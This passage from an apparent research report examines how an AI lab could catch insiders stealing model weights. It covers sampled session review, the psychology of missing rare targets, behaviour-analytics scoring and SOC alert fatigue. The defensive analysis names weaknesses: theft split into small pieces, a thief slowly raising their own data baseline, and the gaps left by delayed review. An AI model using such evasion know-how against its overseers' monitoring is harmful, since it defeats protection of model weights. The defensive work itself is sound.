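Reviewing a sample of sessions is much more likely to catch repeated misuse than a single act. Suppose an employee uses privileged access once a day to read about colleagues' unreleased research. If the lab reviews 2% of sessions and reviewers recognize misuse in 70% of the sessions they watch that contain it, the lab has a 96% chance of catching the employee at least once in a year of 230 working days. If the employee does it once a week for 46 weeks, the chance is 48%. If the employee instead copies a model once, the chance of catching that is 1.4%.

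The inspection models also differ on this point. In von Stengel's game, the insider may violate several times, but the first detected violation ends the game. In *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017), an inspector can check at most one of two people in each period and wants to minimise the number of violations over time, giving less weight to later ones. Counting violations makes sense for snooping, because each act does some harm.

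It makes less sense for a model that someone steals in pieces, because the early pieces may be useless without the last one. Von Stengel allows for this by letting the reward vary from theft to theft, and gives the example of someone collecting enough nuclear material for a bomb. In his game, the inspector's best schedule depends only on the penalty relative to the reward and on how many periods and inspections remain, so the inspector doesn't need to know whether any thefts have already succeeded. But his inspector can detect a theft only by being there when it happens. A lab with recordings can go back to last month's sessions, which helps considerably if catching the thief late is still useful.

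Avenhaus and Krieger distinguish between inspectors who want to detect a violation as early as possible and those who must detect it within a critical time. For nuclear inspectors, the critical time is how long it takes to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon, which the International Atomic Energy Agency puts at between seven days for plutonium metal and a year for low-enriched uranium. Model weights need no conversion, so for a theft in one session the critical time may be only as long as the copying takes. Any review after the session would then be too late.

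When an insider steals a model in pieces, delaying review reduces the chance of catching the thief before the last piece is taken. Suppose the insider takes 20 pieces, one each working day. If the lab reviews its 2% sample every evening, 19 of the theft sessions could come up for review before the last piece is taken, and the lab has a 23.5% chance of catching the thief by then. If each review comes ten working days later, only the first nine sessions could be reviewed in time, and the chance falls to 12%.

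## How reliably does a person spot a rare breach in a recording?

The sampling calculations assumed that a reviewer who opens a bad session recognises it 70% of the time. There may be no study that measures this for privileged sessions. The closest experiments tested people watching a dial, searching baggage images or looking for letters on a screen. The results suggest that 70% is reasonable for the kinds of theft a reviewer expects, and probably too high for other kinds.

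### Attention during a long watch

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study how well radar operators kept up their attention. His participants watched a pointer that moved around a blank dial in equal steps, once a second. They had to report when it jumped a double step, which happened about 12 times in 20 minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two-hour session.

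Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that Mackworth could reduce or remove it with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance, but that urging people to pay attention made no difference.

Most of the decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* puts the typical onset at 15 minutes, or as little as eight when the work is very demanding. Someone who watched a two-hour session at normal speed would watch most of it after the decline had set in.

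Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets as a watch goes on. Watchers may get worse at telling targets from everything else, they may demand more evidence before they report one, or they may look away or think about something else. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies. The ability to distinguish targets fell by an average of roughly 0.7 standard deviations between the start and end of a watch. Earlier reviewers had mostly blamed a growing reluctance to report. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause as unsettled.

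For session review, it matters more that Mackworth's signal was brief, so a participant who missed the jump couldn't look again. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded from the evidence available then that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A command in a text log stays on the page until the reviewer scrolls past it, whereas a screen video playing at four times normal speed is rather like Mackworth's dial. A lab that has both kinds of recording should probably give its reviewers the text.

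### Why people miss rare targets

Even an alert reviewer may miss a bad session because bad sessions are so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

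Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people were noticing the rare tools but pressing the "absent" key out of habit. They had 20 young adults search 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 objects for a tool. Half of the participants could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The miss rates were:

| Displays with a tool | No correction key | Correction key, first answers | Correction key, after corrections |
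|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were errors of action, which people can fix if they get the chance. But each group had only ten people, so the test could easily have failed to detect a real difference between 4% and 10%. Participants also answered in less than three seconds on average, and a reviewer who spends ten minutes on a session is much less likely to hit the wrong key.

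Later researchers found misses that a correction key could not fix. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) reports four experiments and, as its title indicates, attributes the misses to perception. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters. In the ordinary version of the task, the students missed 32% of the targets and never looked at more than half of those they missed. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers one explanation for such lapses, based on an experiment with 60 members of the public.

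Rarity also makes people more reluctant to report finding something. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people shifted towards answering "absent" by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably decline. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners did not differ reliably from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

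The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every answer whether they were right. Session reviewers rarely get that feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the problem. But Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and people without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools. Without feedback, reviewers could also err in the opposite direction. In sorting tasks described by Caruso and colleagues, people widened a category as examples of it became rarer. A reviewer who never sees a theft might slowly come to regard ordinary work as suspicious.

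Most of these experiments used targets that appeared in 2–5% of displays, but at the example lab only one session in 23,000, or about 0.004%, is bad. The nearest evidence comes from *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, which draws on millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game about baggage screening. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players had little to lose, but if session reviewers also spotted only 27% of the breaches they watched, a 2% sample would have a 5% chance of catching at least one of ten bad sessions, instead of 13%.

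### Screeners, radiologists and CCTV operators

The evidence from real workplaces is less complete. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, but these are the worst reported figures, not averages. Airports that test their screeners with fake threats must have far better data, but Becker and colleagues note that the results are classified.

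Radiologists work at a pace closer to a session reviewer's. According to Fleck and Mitroff, they spend 30 to 90 seconds on each X-ray and view fewer than 100 images a day. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a 2003 study by Gur and colleagues in which rarity made no significant difference to accuracy. But according to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, breast screening misses around 20% or 30% of cancers, and about half of those misses may happen because cancers are rare. Working slowly may help, but it doesn't clearly solve the problem.

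Monitoring CCTV is similar to watching a screen recording. *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?* describes an experiment on whether experienced and inexperienced CCTV operators notice unexpected events during live monitoring. Inattentional blindness means failing to see something in plain view because one is attending to something else. Earlier research cited in the paper suggests that people are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it resembles what they are looking for. A reviewer looking for large file transfers could therefore miss a command that changes who has access to a folder.

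### How session review differs

Unlike a baggage screener at a busy checkpoint, a session reviewer can pause and replay the recording, search the log for every command that writes a file, and return to a session an hour later if something bothers her. These abilities should reduce the number of actions she overlooks.

A reviewer may see the decisive action and still not recognize it as a breach. A screener who sees a gun in a bag knows it should not be there, but the reviewer in the notebook example can see the command that saves eight gigabytes of tensors and not know whether it is theft. If she noticed the decisive command in 90% of bad sessions and took it seriously in 75% of those, her sensitivity would be about 68%. Better playback tools could improve only the first figure. The second depends on how well she knows the project and how readily she accepts an innocent explanation, and after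 thousands of harmless sessions she may accept one too readily.

### Breaks, second readers and marked events

Breaks are a simple way to counter fading attention. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which people's performance declined much less when they had a 30-second interruption every five minutes than when they watched without a pause. A lab could move its reviewers to other work after 20 or 30 minutes, which is long enough for two or three quick reviews of text logs. But breaks probably do little to offset the effect of rarity, because a rested reviewer still expects to find nothing.

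Researchers have tried many ways to make people search more thoroughly for rare targets, mostly without success, and Becker and colleagues list several. People still missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, even when they were made to wait before answering or shown which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Filming participants improved their detection overall, but rarity reduced it just as much as before.

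One study found that adding a second reader reduces the effect of rarity, and another found that it does not. Two reviewers' misses are unlikely to be independent. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice, and in one condition they missed the target both times in 17.8% of displays, more than chance would produce. Two reviewers who each catch 70% of bad sessions would together catch 91% if their misses were independent, but about 82% if 15% of bad sessions looked innocent to everyone and only their other misses were independent.

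Even if two reviewers miss breaches independently of each other, a lab that reviews only a sample should usually spend the extra hours on new sessions. Reading a 2% sample twice would give a 17% chance of catching at least one of ten bad sessions, whereas reading a 4% sample once would give 25%. A second reader makes more sense for flagged sessions, because the lab cannot substitute other sessions for them.

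Jumping between marked events shortens a reviewer's work and, if the marks are any good, raises the share of suspicious material in what she sees. The increase may still be small. With the flagging method assumed earlier, only about one flagged session in 290 is bad, which is rarer than the targets in Wolfe and colleagues' experiment.

Marks may also draw attention away from the unmarked parts of a session. Becker and colleagues found that when one kind of target became more common, people looked first at objects that resembled it. The experiment didn't involve reviewing logs, but a lab could guard against the same habit by having reviewers read a few randomly chosen unmarked stretches of each session.

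### Planted test sessions

Airports use threat image projection, which inserts pictures of fictional weapons and bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, the system is meant to make targets more frequent, give screeners feedback they would otherwise lack, and measure their performance. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection was better at airports that had adopted the system than at those that had not. In the US, screeners whose monthly score falls below a standard must take remedial training.

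Becker and colleagues tested a similar method in the laboratory. In their last experiment, 81 students searched for two letters, each present in 10% of 150 ordinary displays. Adding 50 planted displays, all with a target, raised the share of ordinary targets students found from 68.7% to 74.4%. False alarms stayed below 1.8%. The planted displays helped even when nobody told the students that these were tests, although students who got feedback did better overall.

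Detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared in most of the planted displays, rising from 70.5% to 78.9%. The small rise for the other letter could have been chance. In an earlier experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the planted displays. A lab that planted only crude bulk downloads might therefore train its reviewers to notice bulk downloads and little else.

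To plant a session, a lab could have trusted staff stage a theft in a real notebook, with a matching access request and storage logs, and add the recording to the review queue. As soon as reviewers have judged a planted session, the lab should tell them that the theft was staged. It should not confirm every harmless session they clear, because hearing repeatedly that nothing is wrong could make them more reluctant to flag a session.

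Planting enough sessions to change what reviewers expect would add a lot of reviewing. In the block of Becker and colleagues' last experiment that included planted displays, students saw 50 of them among 150 ordinary ones, or one in four. To match that proportion, the example lab would have to add about 1,500 planted sessions to its 4,600 reviews. Adding only 50 would raise the frequency of bad sessions to about 1%, and at that frequency Wolfe and colleagues' participants still missed 30%.

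Fifty are enough for a rough measurement. Suppose reviewers find 35 of them. The estimated sensitivity is 35/50, or 70%, and the standard error is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 50) ≈ 0.065

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about 57% to 83%. The lab would need 200 planted sessions to halve the interval's width.

For a lab that reviews few sessions, the remaining uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters. If ten sessions are bad and the lab reviews 2% of all sessions, its chance of catching at least one bad session is 11% at a sensitivity of 57% and 15% at a sensitivity of 83%. Reviewing more sessions would help far more than measuring sensitivity precisely. Fifty tests are also too few to compare individual reviewers. If five reviewers get ten tests each, one who finds eight breaches and one who finds six may be equally good.

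The lab also has to count how many harmless sessions its reviewers flag, because a reviewer who flagged every session would find all 50 planted ones without distinguishing them from the harmless ones.

The confidence interval accounts only for chance, and the average detection rate can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the reviewers found all 25 planted bulk copies to an outside address but only ten of the 25 planted thefts in small pieces. The average is still 70%, but the estimate for thefts in small pieces is 40%, with an interval from about 21% to 59%. An insider who knows how the lab reviews sessions would presumably steal in small pieces.

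## How far can behaviour analytics narrow what people must review?

Behaviour analytics software learns how a user or group normally works and scores each new session by how far it departs from that pattern. Reviewers open the highest-scoring sessions first. In one detailed simulation, the best programs found about two-thirds of attacks while raising no more than ten false alerts a day. If the example lab could match that, its reviewers could open about 1% of sessions and still see most of the bad ones. There is little evidence that it could, because the published tests mostly use invented employees or attacks by outsiders.

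### How a program scores a session

The program first turns each session's log into features it can compare, such as the commands the user ran, the files they opened, how much data they saved, the time of day and where they transferred any data. It also needs a rule for where a session begins and ends. *Insight-LLM* (2025), a paper on detecting insiders from office logs, counts everything between logon and logoff as one session. For a notebook, the lab could use the time between opening and closing it.

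Next, the program builds a baseline from earlier sessions. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this in a simulated company of 200 people, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. The baselines covered people, devices, services and jobs. The program raised a signal when a combination appeared for the first time, such as a person with a new device, or when a volume was far from its mean.

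A common way to score a volume is to count how many standard deviations it is from the mean. If a researcher saves an average of 2 gigabytes per session, with a standard deviation of 2, saving 8 gigabytes is three standard deviations above the mean. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (Angdembay, 2026) describes a different method, in which a language model reads a day's activity as text and predicts each next piece. The score is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A piece given a probability of one half contributes 0.7, and one given a probability of one in a thousand contributes 6.9.

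The program then has to combine several signals into one score. In the version Canale recommends, each signal has a strength s between 0 and 1, and the program discounts signals that go off often. If a signal goes off f times a day, its weight is

w = s / (1 + f/10)

and the combined risk is

1 − (1 − w₁)(1 − w₂)(1 − w₃)…

Each further signal raises the risk, which can never exceed 1. Canale's program keeps a running total for each person or machine, and the total halves every six hours, but the formula works equally well for a single session.

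The table below applies it to two sessions. The first is the afternoon notebook session described earlier, in which a researcher saved eight gigabytes of tensors and ran a script from his home folder. In the second, he does the same at 23:30, after loading another team's checkpoint, and then sends the file to an outside address that nobody on his team has used. The strengths and frequencies are guesses.

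| Signal | Strength (s) | Times a day (f) | Weight (w) | Afternoon session | Night session |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusually large save | 0.6 | 20 | 0.20 | Yes | Yes |
| Script new to this user | 0.5 | 40 | 0.10 | Yes | Yes |
| Unusual hour | 0.4 | 30 | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Another team's checkpoint | 0.6 | 5 | 0.40 | No | Yes |
| New outside address | 0.9 | 2 | 0.75 | No | Yes |
| **Combined risk** | | | | **0.28** | **0.90** |

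Finally, the program ranks the day's sessions by risk. The night session would be at or near the top, and a reviewer would probably open it. The afternoon session would be well down the list. Its score would still be 0.28 if the researcher were taking the model out in pieces and doing the copying outside the notebook.

In Canale's simulation, results depended heavily on how the program combined signals. Behaviour baselines alone found 56% of attacks and raised 317 false alerts a day. Combining them with hand-written rules and a weak discount for common signals found 62% and raised 290. The stronger discount in the formula above also found 62% but raised only 30. Canale then let the program learn exceptions for rules that kept going off on harmless activity. This cut false alerts to 11 a day, and the program found 63% of attacks. A version that also passed some of the risk from one person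 or machine to connected ones found 71% within a limit of ten false alerts a day.

Canale considers these results best cases, because the simulated company logs everything and can always match an account to a person. When the company was ten times larger and the limit was still ten false alerts a day, recall halved. Canale also ran the programs on 58 days of real login records that included a known exercise by a red team (people hired to play the attackers). Working from login records alone, the programs found the red team's activity within the limit only once.

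### Why most alerts are false

Because bad sessions are so rare, the flagging method assumed earlier gave nearly 290 alerts for each one it found. To see how much better a detector would have to be, take a base rate b, a recall r and a false-positive rate q. The precision is

br / (br + (1 − b)q)

At the example lab, a detector with 90% recall flags nine of the ten bad sessions, and its precision then depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate:

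| False-positive rate | True alerts a year | False alerts a year | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 2,300 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 230 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 9 | 23 | 28% |
| 0.004% | 9 | 9 | 50% |

For half of its alerts to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless session in 25,000. Better recall would hardly help, because even if the detector in the first row caught all ten bad sessions, its precision would be only 0.43%.

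In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied this reasoning to a small computer network with a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, would give a base rate of one in 50,000. If a detector caught every intrusion and gave a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be correct. With a false alarm on one in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson concluded that detectors needed a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000, partly because security staff would soon ignore a system that was usually wrong. The only results then published for detectors of unusual behaviour came from a 1993 study, and their false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high.

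*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on sorting alerts, cites measurements from one large SOC where only about one in 10,000 daily alerts was linked to a real attack.

A detector with low precision can still help the example lab. With 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, it flags 2,309 sessions a year, or about ten per working day. If people review all of them and recognise 70% of the bad ones, the lab has a 63% chance of catching any particular bad session. Reviewing a random sample of 4,600 sessions, about twice as many, gives a 1.4% chance. Even if reviewers recognised only 27% of the bad sessions they reviewed, the rate at which the airport game's players spotted the rarest items, the chance with the detector would be 24%.

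Recall therefore matters more to the lab than precision, at least while it has enough people to review ten alerts a day. The lab cannot measure recall from its own alerts. A random 1% of sessions would include about 1% of the bad ones, so even a detector with 10% recall would be ten times better than chance if it flagged 1% of sessions.

### Ranking alerts by risk

Many security teams already use a simpler method, risk-based alerting, which needs no training period. They add up the alerts for each user or machine instead of reviewing every alert separately. A crashing PDF reader, a new user account and a burst of outgoing traffic may each be too minor to investigate, but all three on one computer in one day could mean that malware is stealing data. Splunk, which sells log-analysis software, has popularised the method, and its customers have reported large drops in false alerts.

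In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the first systematic test of risk-based alerting. They collected 12 rules from Splunk's documentation, talks and code, and reduced most of them to three hypotheses about which alerts are likely to be true. They then added two hypotheses of their own and tested all five on eight sets of alerts.

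Their main measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. These are the averages across the eight datasets, using the best time window for each hypothesis:

| An alert is more likely to be true if | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
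| its rule has a high severity level | 0.72 |
| many alerts occur close together on the same machine | 0.81 |
| many different rules go off close together on the same machine | 0.87 |
| its type is rare | 0.48 |
| it does not recur at regular times | 0.57 |
| all five hypotheses combined | 0.92 |

Uetz and colleagues chose the combined score's weights for each dataset using only the other seven, which makes the 0.92 a fairer estimate of performance on new data. The poor result for rarity is a concern for behaviour analytics, where novelty is a standard signal. One attack can set off thousands of identical alerts, which are then no longer rare.

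A high AUROC can go with low precision because AUROC does not depend on how many false alerts there are. The hardest of the eight datasets had 44 true alerts and 9,142 false ones. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.99 on it and ranked 43 of the 44 true alerts in the top 10%, compared with about 29 when ranking by severity. That would help an analyst with time for only a tenth of the alerts, but they would still have to open more than 900 to find the 43, a precision of under 5%. The base rate in this dataset is also about 110 times the example lab's.

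At the lab, an AUROC of 0.92 would mean that, on average, about 8% of harmless sessions, or 18,400 a year, outrank a bad one. How many bad sessions the lab finds depends on where each of the ten ranks. Nine could be at the very top, with the tenth below 80% of the harmless sessions, or all ten could be just below the top 8%. The AUROC is 0.92 in both cases, but a lab that reviewed only the top 1% would find nine bad sessions in the first and none in the second. A lab should therefore ask a vendor what recall the product achieves within the number of sessions the lab can review.

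The tests by Uetz and colleagues also provide little evidence about insiders. Seven of the eight datasets come from testbeds with simulated users. The eighth contains real harmless activity from a company's servers, but its attack was staged. Most of the attackers break in from outside and work through several steps, so many different rules go off on the same machine. A researcher who copies weights under their own account might set off one rule or none. Most of the alerts also lacked usernames, so the tests grouped them by machine rather than by person.

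The best results depend on a time window that includes alerts from shortly after the one being scored. This delays the score by half the window's length, or 30 minutes for a one-hour window. When Uetz and colleagues used only earlier alerts, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.75. The delay doesn't matter if the lab reviews recordings the next day, but anyone hoping to stop a copy in progress would have to use the weaker score.

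### Tests on insiders and on command lines

Most research on detecting insider threats uses synthetic data from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University. According to *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* (2025), the data imitate the logs of 1,000 employees over 17 months. The most widely used version includes 70 malicious employees, a proportion equivalent to 35 at the example lab.

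Detectors look more precise in data with so many insiders than they would at a real company. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026), which wrongly describes the CERT data as real, uses a subset in which 966 of 76,622 daily records, or about 1.3%, are malicious. Its most precise detector on this subset used only email data, and 22.5% of the days it flagged were malicious. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would be about 0.1% at the example lab's base rate.

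The content of the CERT logs is also unrealistic. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Chimera*, asked five security experts to rate samples from several datasets for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. CERT scored 1.78, mainly because its text is mostly random words. TWOS, a dataset recorded from real students during a five-day competition, scored 4.25. But TWOS covers only six teams, and the students were active around the clock, unlike most office workers.

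Yu and colleagues then had language models play the staff of three 20-person organisations for a month, and some of the models carried out attacks. They tested four detectors using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. The detectors scored 0.91 to 0.96 on the CERT data but only 0.69 to 0.82 on the new data. Detectors trained on the CERT data typically flagged everything in the new data as malicious. The new data have their own problem, since about a fifth of the log entries belong to attacks.

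*OrgForge-IT* (2026) points out that the CERT data contain no cases in which someone gathers and prepares files in several phases before taking them. For model theft, this may be the most serious gap in the data, because an insider who knows about session review would probably choose that method. A detector could do very well on CERT without ever being tested on it.

Research on command lines comes closer to what a notebook log contains, though it usually concerns outside attackers. Harmless and malicious commands can be nearly identical. *Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (2025) gives examples of commands that open a network connection and attach a program to it. Such a command is harmless if the program just repeats its input, but it can give an attacker control of the machine if the program is a command shell. A rule broad enough to catch every variant of the attack would produce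 more false alerts than analysts could handle.

Looking at commands in sequence should help, because someone who looks up their own username, lists the other accounts and then extracts stored passwords is more suspicious than someone who does just one of these. *SENTINEL* (Shoeb, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for Windows commands that considers up to five commands from the same hour. In a test on 50 commands from a Chinese state hacking campaign and 50 similar harmless ones, it caught 94% of the malicious commands and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless ones. Without the comparison between commands, its accuracy fell by only two percentage points.

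Two older methods did much worse, catching 50% and 58% of the malicious commands, although both had been more than 98% accurate on ordinary test data. That data had about 15 harmless commands for every malicious one, so a program that labelled every command harmless would have been 94% accurate.

At a stricter setting, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the new detector caught 81.8% of malicious commands. The false-positive rate applies to single commands, so a session with 200 harmless commands would have an 18% chance of at least one false alert, and the example lab would have to review more than 41,000 sessions a year. The 0.1% estimate is also uncertain, because the whole dataset contains only 6,613 harmless commands, and 0.1% of those is about seven.

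### Why researchers are hard to profile

A baseline works best for people whose work varies little, such as a payroll clerk who opens the same records each month. It works less well for a researcher, who may inspect three layers of a small model one week and compare forty checkpoints of a large one the next.

Theft is harder to detect when a person's normal work varies widely. If a researcher saves an average of 40 gigabytes per session, with a standard deviation of 60, a theft of 150 gigabytes is less than two standard deviations above the mean, and a theft of 8 gigabytes is below it.

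It also produces false alerts whenever the work changes. Suppose each of the lab's 500 researchers starts a new project four times a year, and the program flags every session for the first five working days because the files and tools are new. That would be 20,000 false alerts a year, nearly nine times as many as a 1% false-positive rate would produce. Canale's simulation may understate this problem, because its employees are far more alike than real ones. When Canale made them more varied, the programs still ranked in the same order.

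One remedy is to compare researchers with their colleagues as well as with their own past. A checkpoint that is new to one person is less suspicious if nine teammates opened it that week. Splunk users have rules that compare a person's or machine's risk with its peers' risk, but Uetz and colleagues did not test peer comparison separately. Peer comparison works badly for someone whose job has no equivalent, and a thief could go unnoticed on a team that routinely moves a lot of data.

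Comparing people with each other also risks flagging someone for who they are. Angdembay trained a language model on the CERT data and found that its usual AUROC mostly measured how well it could tell people apart. In 99.53% of the pairs behind that figure, the malicious day and the normal day belonged to different people. An analyst reviewing one person's alerts needs to know which of that person's days are unusual. On that task, the model achieved 0.68 when its anomaly score included how well it predicted profile fields such as department and simulated personality, and 0.85 when the score counted only activity. A researcher who works nights because her collaborators are in another time zone might therefore be flagged less often by a score that compares her sessions only with her own earlier ones.

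Another remedy is to compare a session with what the researcher has permission to do. If the access request names a model, a purpose and an output folder, the program can check the session against it even on the first day of a project. Canale's simulation uses a similar check for emergency access, which an engineer may legitimately need at three in the morning. It treats the access as suspicious if there is no open incident. At the lab, the program could raise the risk when someone saves tensors but has permission only to run the model. The comparison works only if requests are specific and somebody other than the researcher approves them. A request for "general research on all checkpoints" would make almost any session look acceptable.

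Reviewers can also tell the program which alerts were false, so that it raises fewer like them. The exceptions in Canale's simulation worked similarly and removed nearly two-thirds of the remaining false alerts without lowering recall. But recall fell by about two-thirds on attacks that Canale designed after the tuning. An exception that stops alerts about one team's large nightly backups may also stop alerts about a theft that resembles a backup.

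Feedback and baselines can both go wrong if the program learns from a theft that nobody noticed. *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection* trains its detector only on data without malicious activity, which is easy to arrange with synthetic logs, but a real lab cannot be sure that last year's sessions were all harmless. Axelsson also warned that an attacker could gradually teach a system to accept bad behaviour as normal. A researcher who saved slightly more data each week could raise their own baseline until copying a whole model no longer stood out. The lab would then have to rely on a fixed limit on data volume or its random checks of low-scoring sessions.

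## What does research show about alert fatigue in security operations centres?

Behaviour analytics would send the example lab's reviewers hundreds of false alerts for every bad session, and security operations centres (SOCs) already work under similar conditions. Good evidence shows that many SOCs receive more alerts than their staff can examine, and that nearly all of these alerts involve no real threat. There is far less evidence that receiving many false alerts makes analysts worse at judging the real ones. People call both problems "alert fatigue", but hiring more analysts would shorten a backlog and might not improve poor judgement.

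### Measuring alert fatigue

Analysts can miss a real attack through overload, when nobody has time to open the alert, or through desensitisation, when an analyst opens it but dismisses it out of habit because hundreds of similar alerts were harmless. More time would help an overloaded analyst, but a desensitised one would probably still dismiss the alert.

Ndichu and colleagues define alert fatigue using three quantities:

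- the uninvestigated rate, which is the share of all alerts on which no analyst made a decision
- the false-positive rate, which they define as the share of harmless alerts that analysts label malicious
- the decline in decision quality, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(t) is an analyst's accuracy at time t in a shift

A SOC has alert fatigue when at least one of these figures exceeds a tolerance the SOC sets for itself, so two SOCs with identical figures could reach opposite conclusions.

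The share of alerts left uninvestigated measures overload, but a manager can cut it to zero by telling staff to close every alert, because an alert closed after three seconds still counts as investigated. Ndichu and colleagues report that analysts also take other shortcuts, such as writing rules that suppress whole groups of alerts or skimming the queue by severity.

The decline in decision quality is meant to measure desensitisation, but accuracy is misleading when attacks are rare. Suppose one alert in 10,000 is real. An analyst who catches every real alert and wrongly escalates 1% of the harmless ones is 99% accurate. If the analyst gives up halfway through the shift and closes everything unread, accuracy rises to 99.99%, and the formula shows an improvement. A SOC would do better to plant test alerts and measure the share that analysts catch. The formula also compares analysts only with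 their own performance earlier in the shift. Someone who became cynical over two years would start each shift at the same low level and show no decline.

The term "false-positive rate" causes confusion because it usually describes a detector's mistakes, not an analyst's. In industry surveys, it tends to mean the share of alerts that are false. The detection method assumed earlier for the example lab flags 1% of harmless sessions, and more than 99% of its alerts are false, so the lab could truthfully give either number as its false-positive rate.

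### What counts as a false alert

For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 SOC staff and then interviewed 21 people from seven SOCs. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate. The researchers recruited through senior managers rather than at random, and five of the seven SOCs sold monitoring to other organisations, so the results may not represent SOCs in general.

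Of the 20 people surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false positives and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming, and four did not. Yet respondents were almost evenly split on whether current systems detected attacks adequately.

The explanation the interviews suggest is that many of the alerts analysts call false are benign triggers, meaning that the rule matched what it was written to match, but the activity was legitimate. One interviewee gave the example of a rule that detects outdated versions of Java. It works correctly, but it goes off constantly at companies that have a lot of outdated Java and have decided to accept it.

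Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues (2019) interviewed SOC staff for *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* and found that managers and analysts disagreed about several aspects of their work. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, those interviews also suggested that analysts did not consider false positives a significant problem, which surprised researchers. This may be because an analyst who thinks of a benign trigger as a correct alert would not count it as a false positive, however much time it wasted.

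The best measurements come from Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*. They studied 115.6 million alerts that a network monitoring tool raised between 2018 and 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a research facility at the University of Illinois. It is the SOC behind the figure, cited earlier, of one alert in 10,000 linked to a real attack. For the period from December 2020 to July 2022, they sorted the alerts by cause:

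| Cause of the alert | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attack attempt | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign trigger | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The share of false positives at this SOC depends on the definition. It is 99.99% if the term covers every alert not caused by a successful attack. If it covers only alerts on harmless activity, the share is between 49% and 73%, depending on what caused the unexplained alerts. If it covers only alerts from misfiring rules, the share is at most 24%.

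Nearly all of the 1,114 true alerts in the table seem to come from one attack. One night in November 2021, an attacker broke into a database server and used it to probe other machines, which set off 1,101 alerts. Even the count of true alerts therefore overstates how often analysts had an attack to find.

The data come from a single SOC and cover only network alerts, so the proportions may be very different elsewhere. The facility also lets outside researchers connect to many of its machines, which most companies would not allow. Most of its more than 17,000 users are researchers, so in that respect it is more like an AI lab than a bank would be.

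### Why industry surveys give such different numbers

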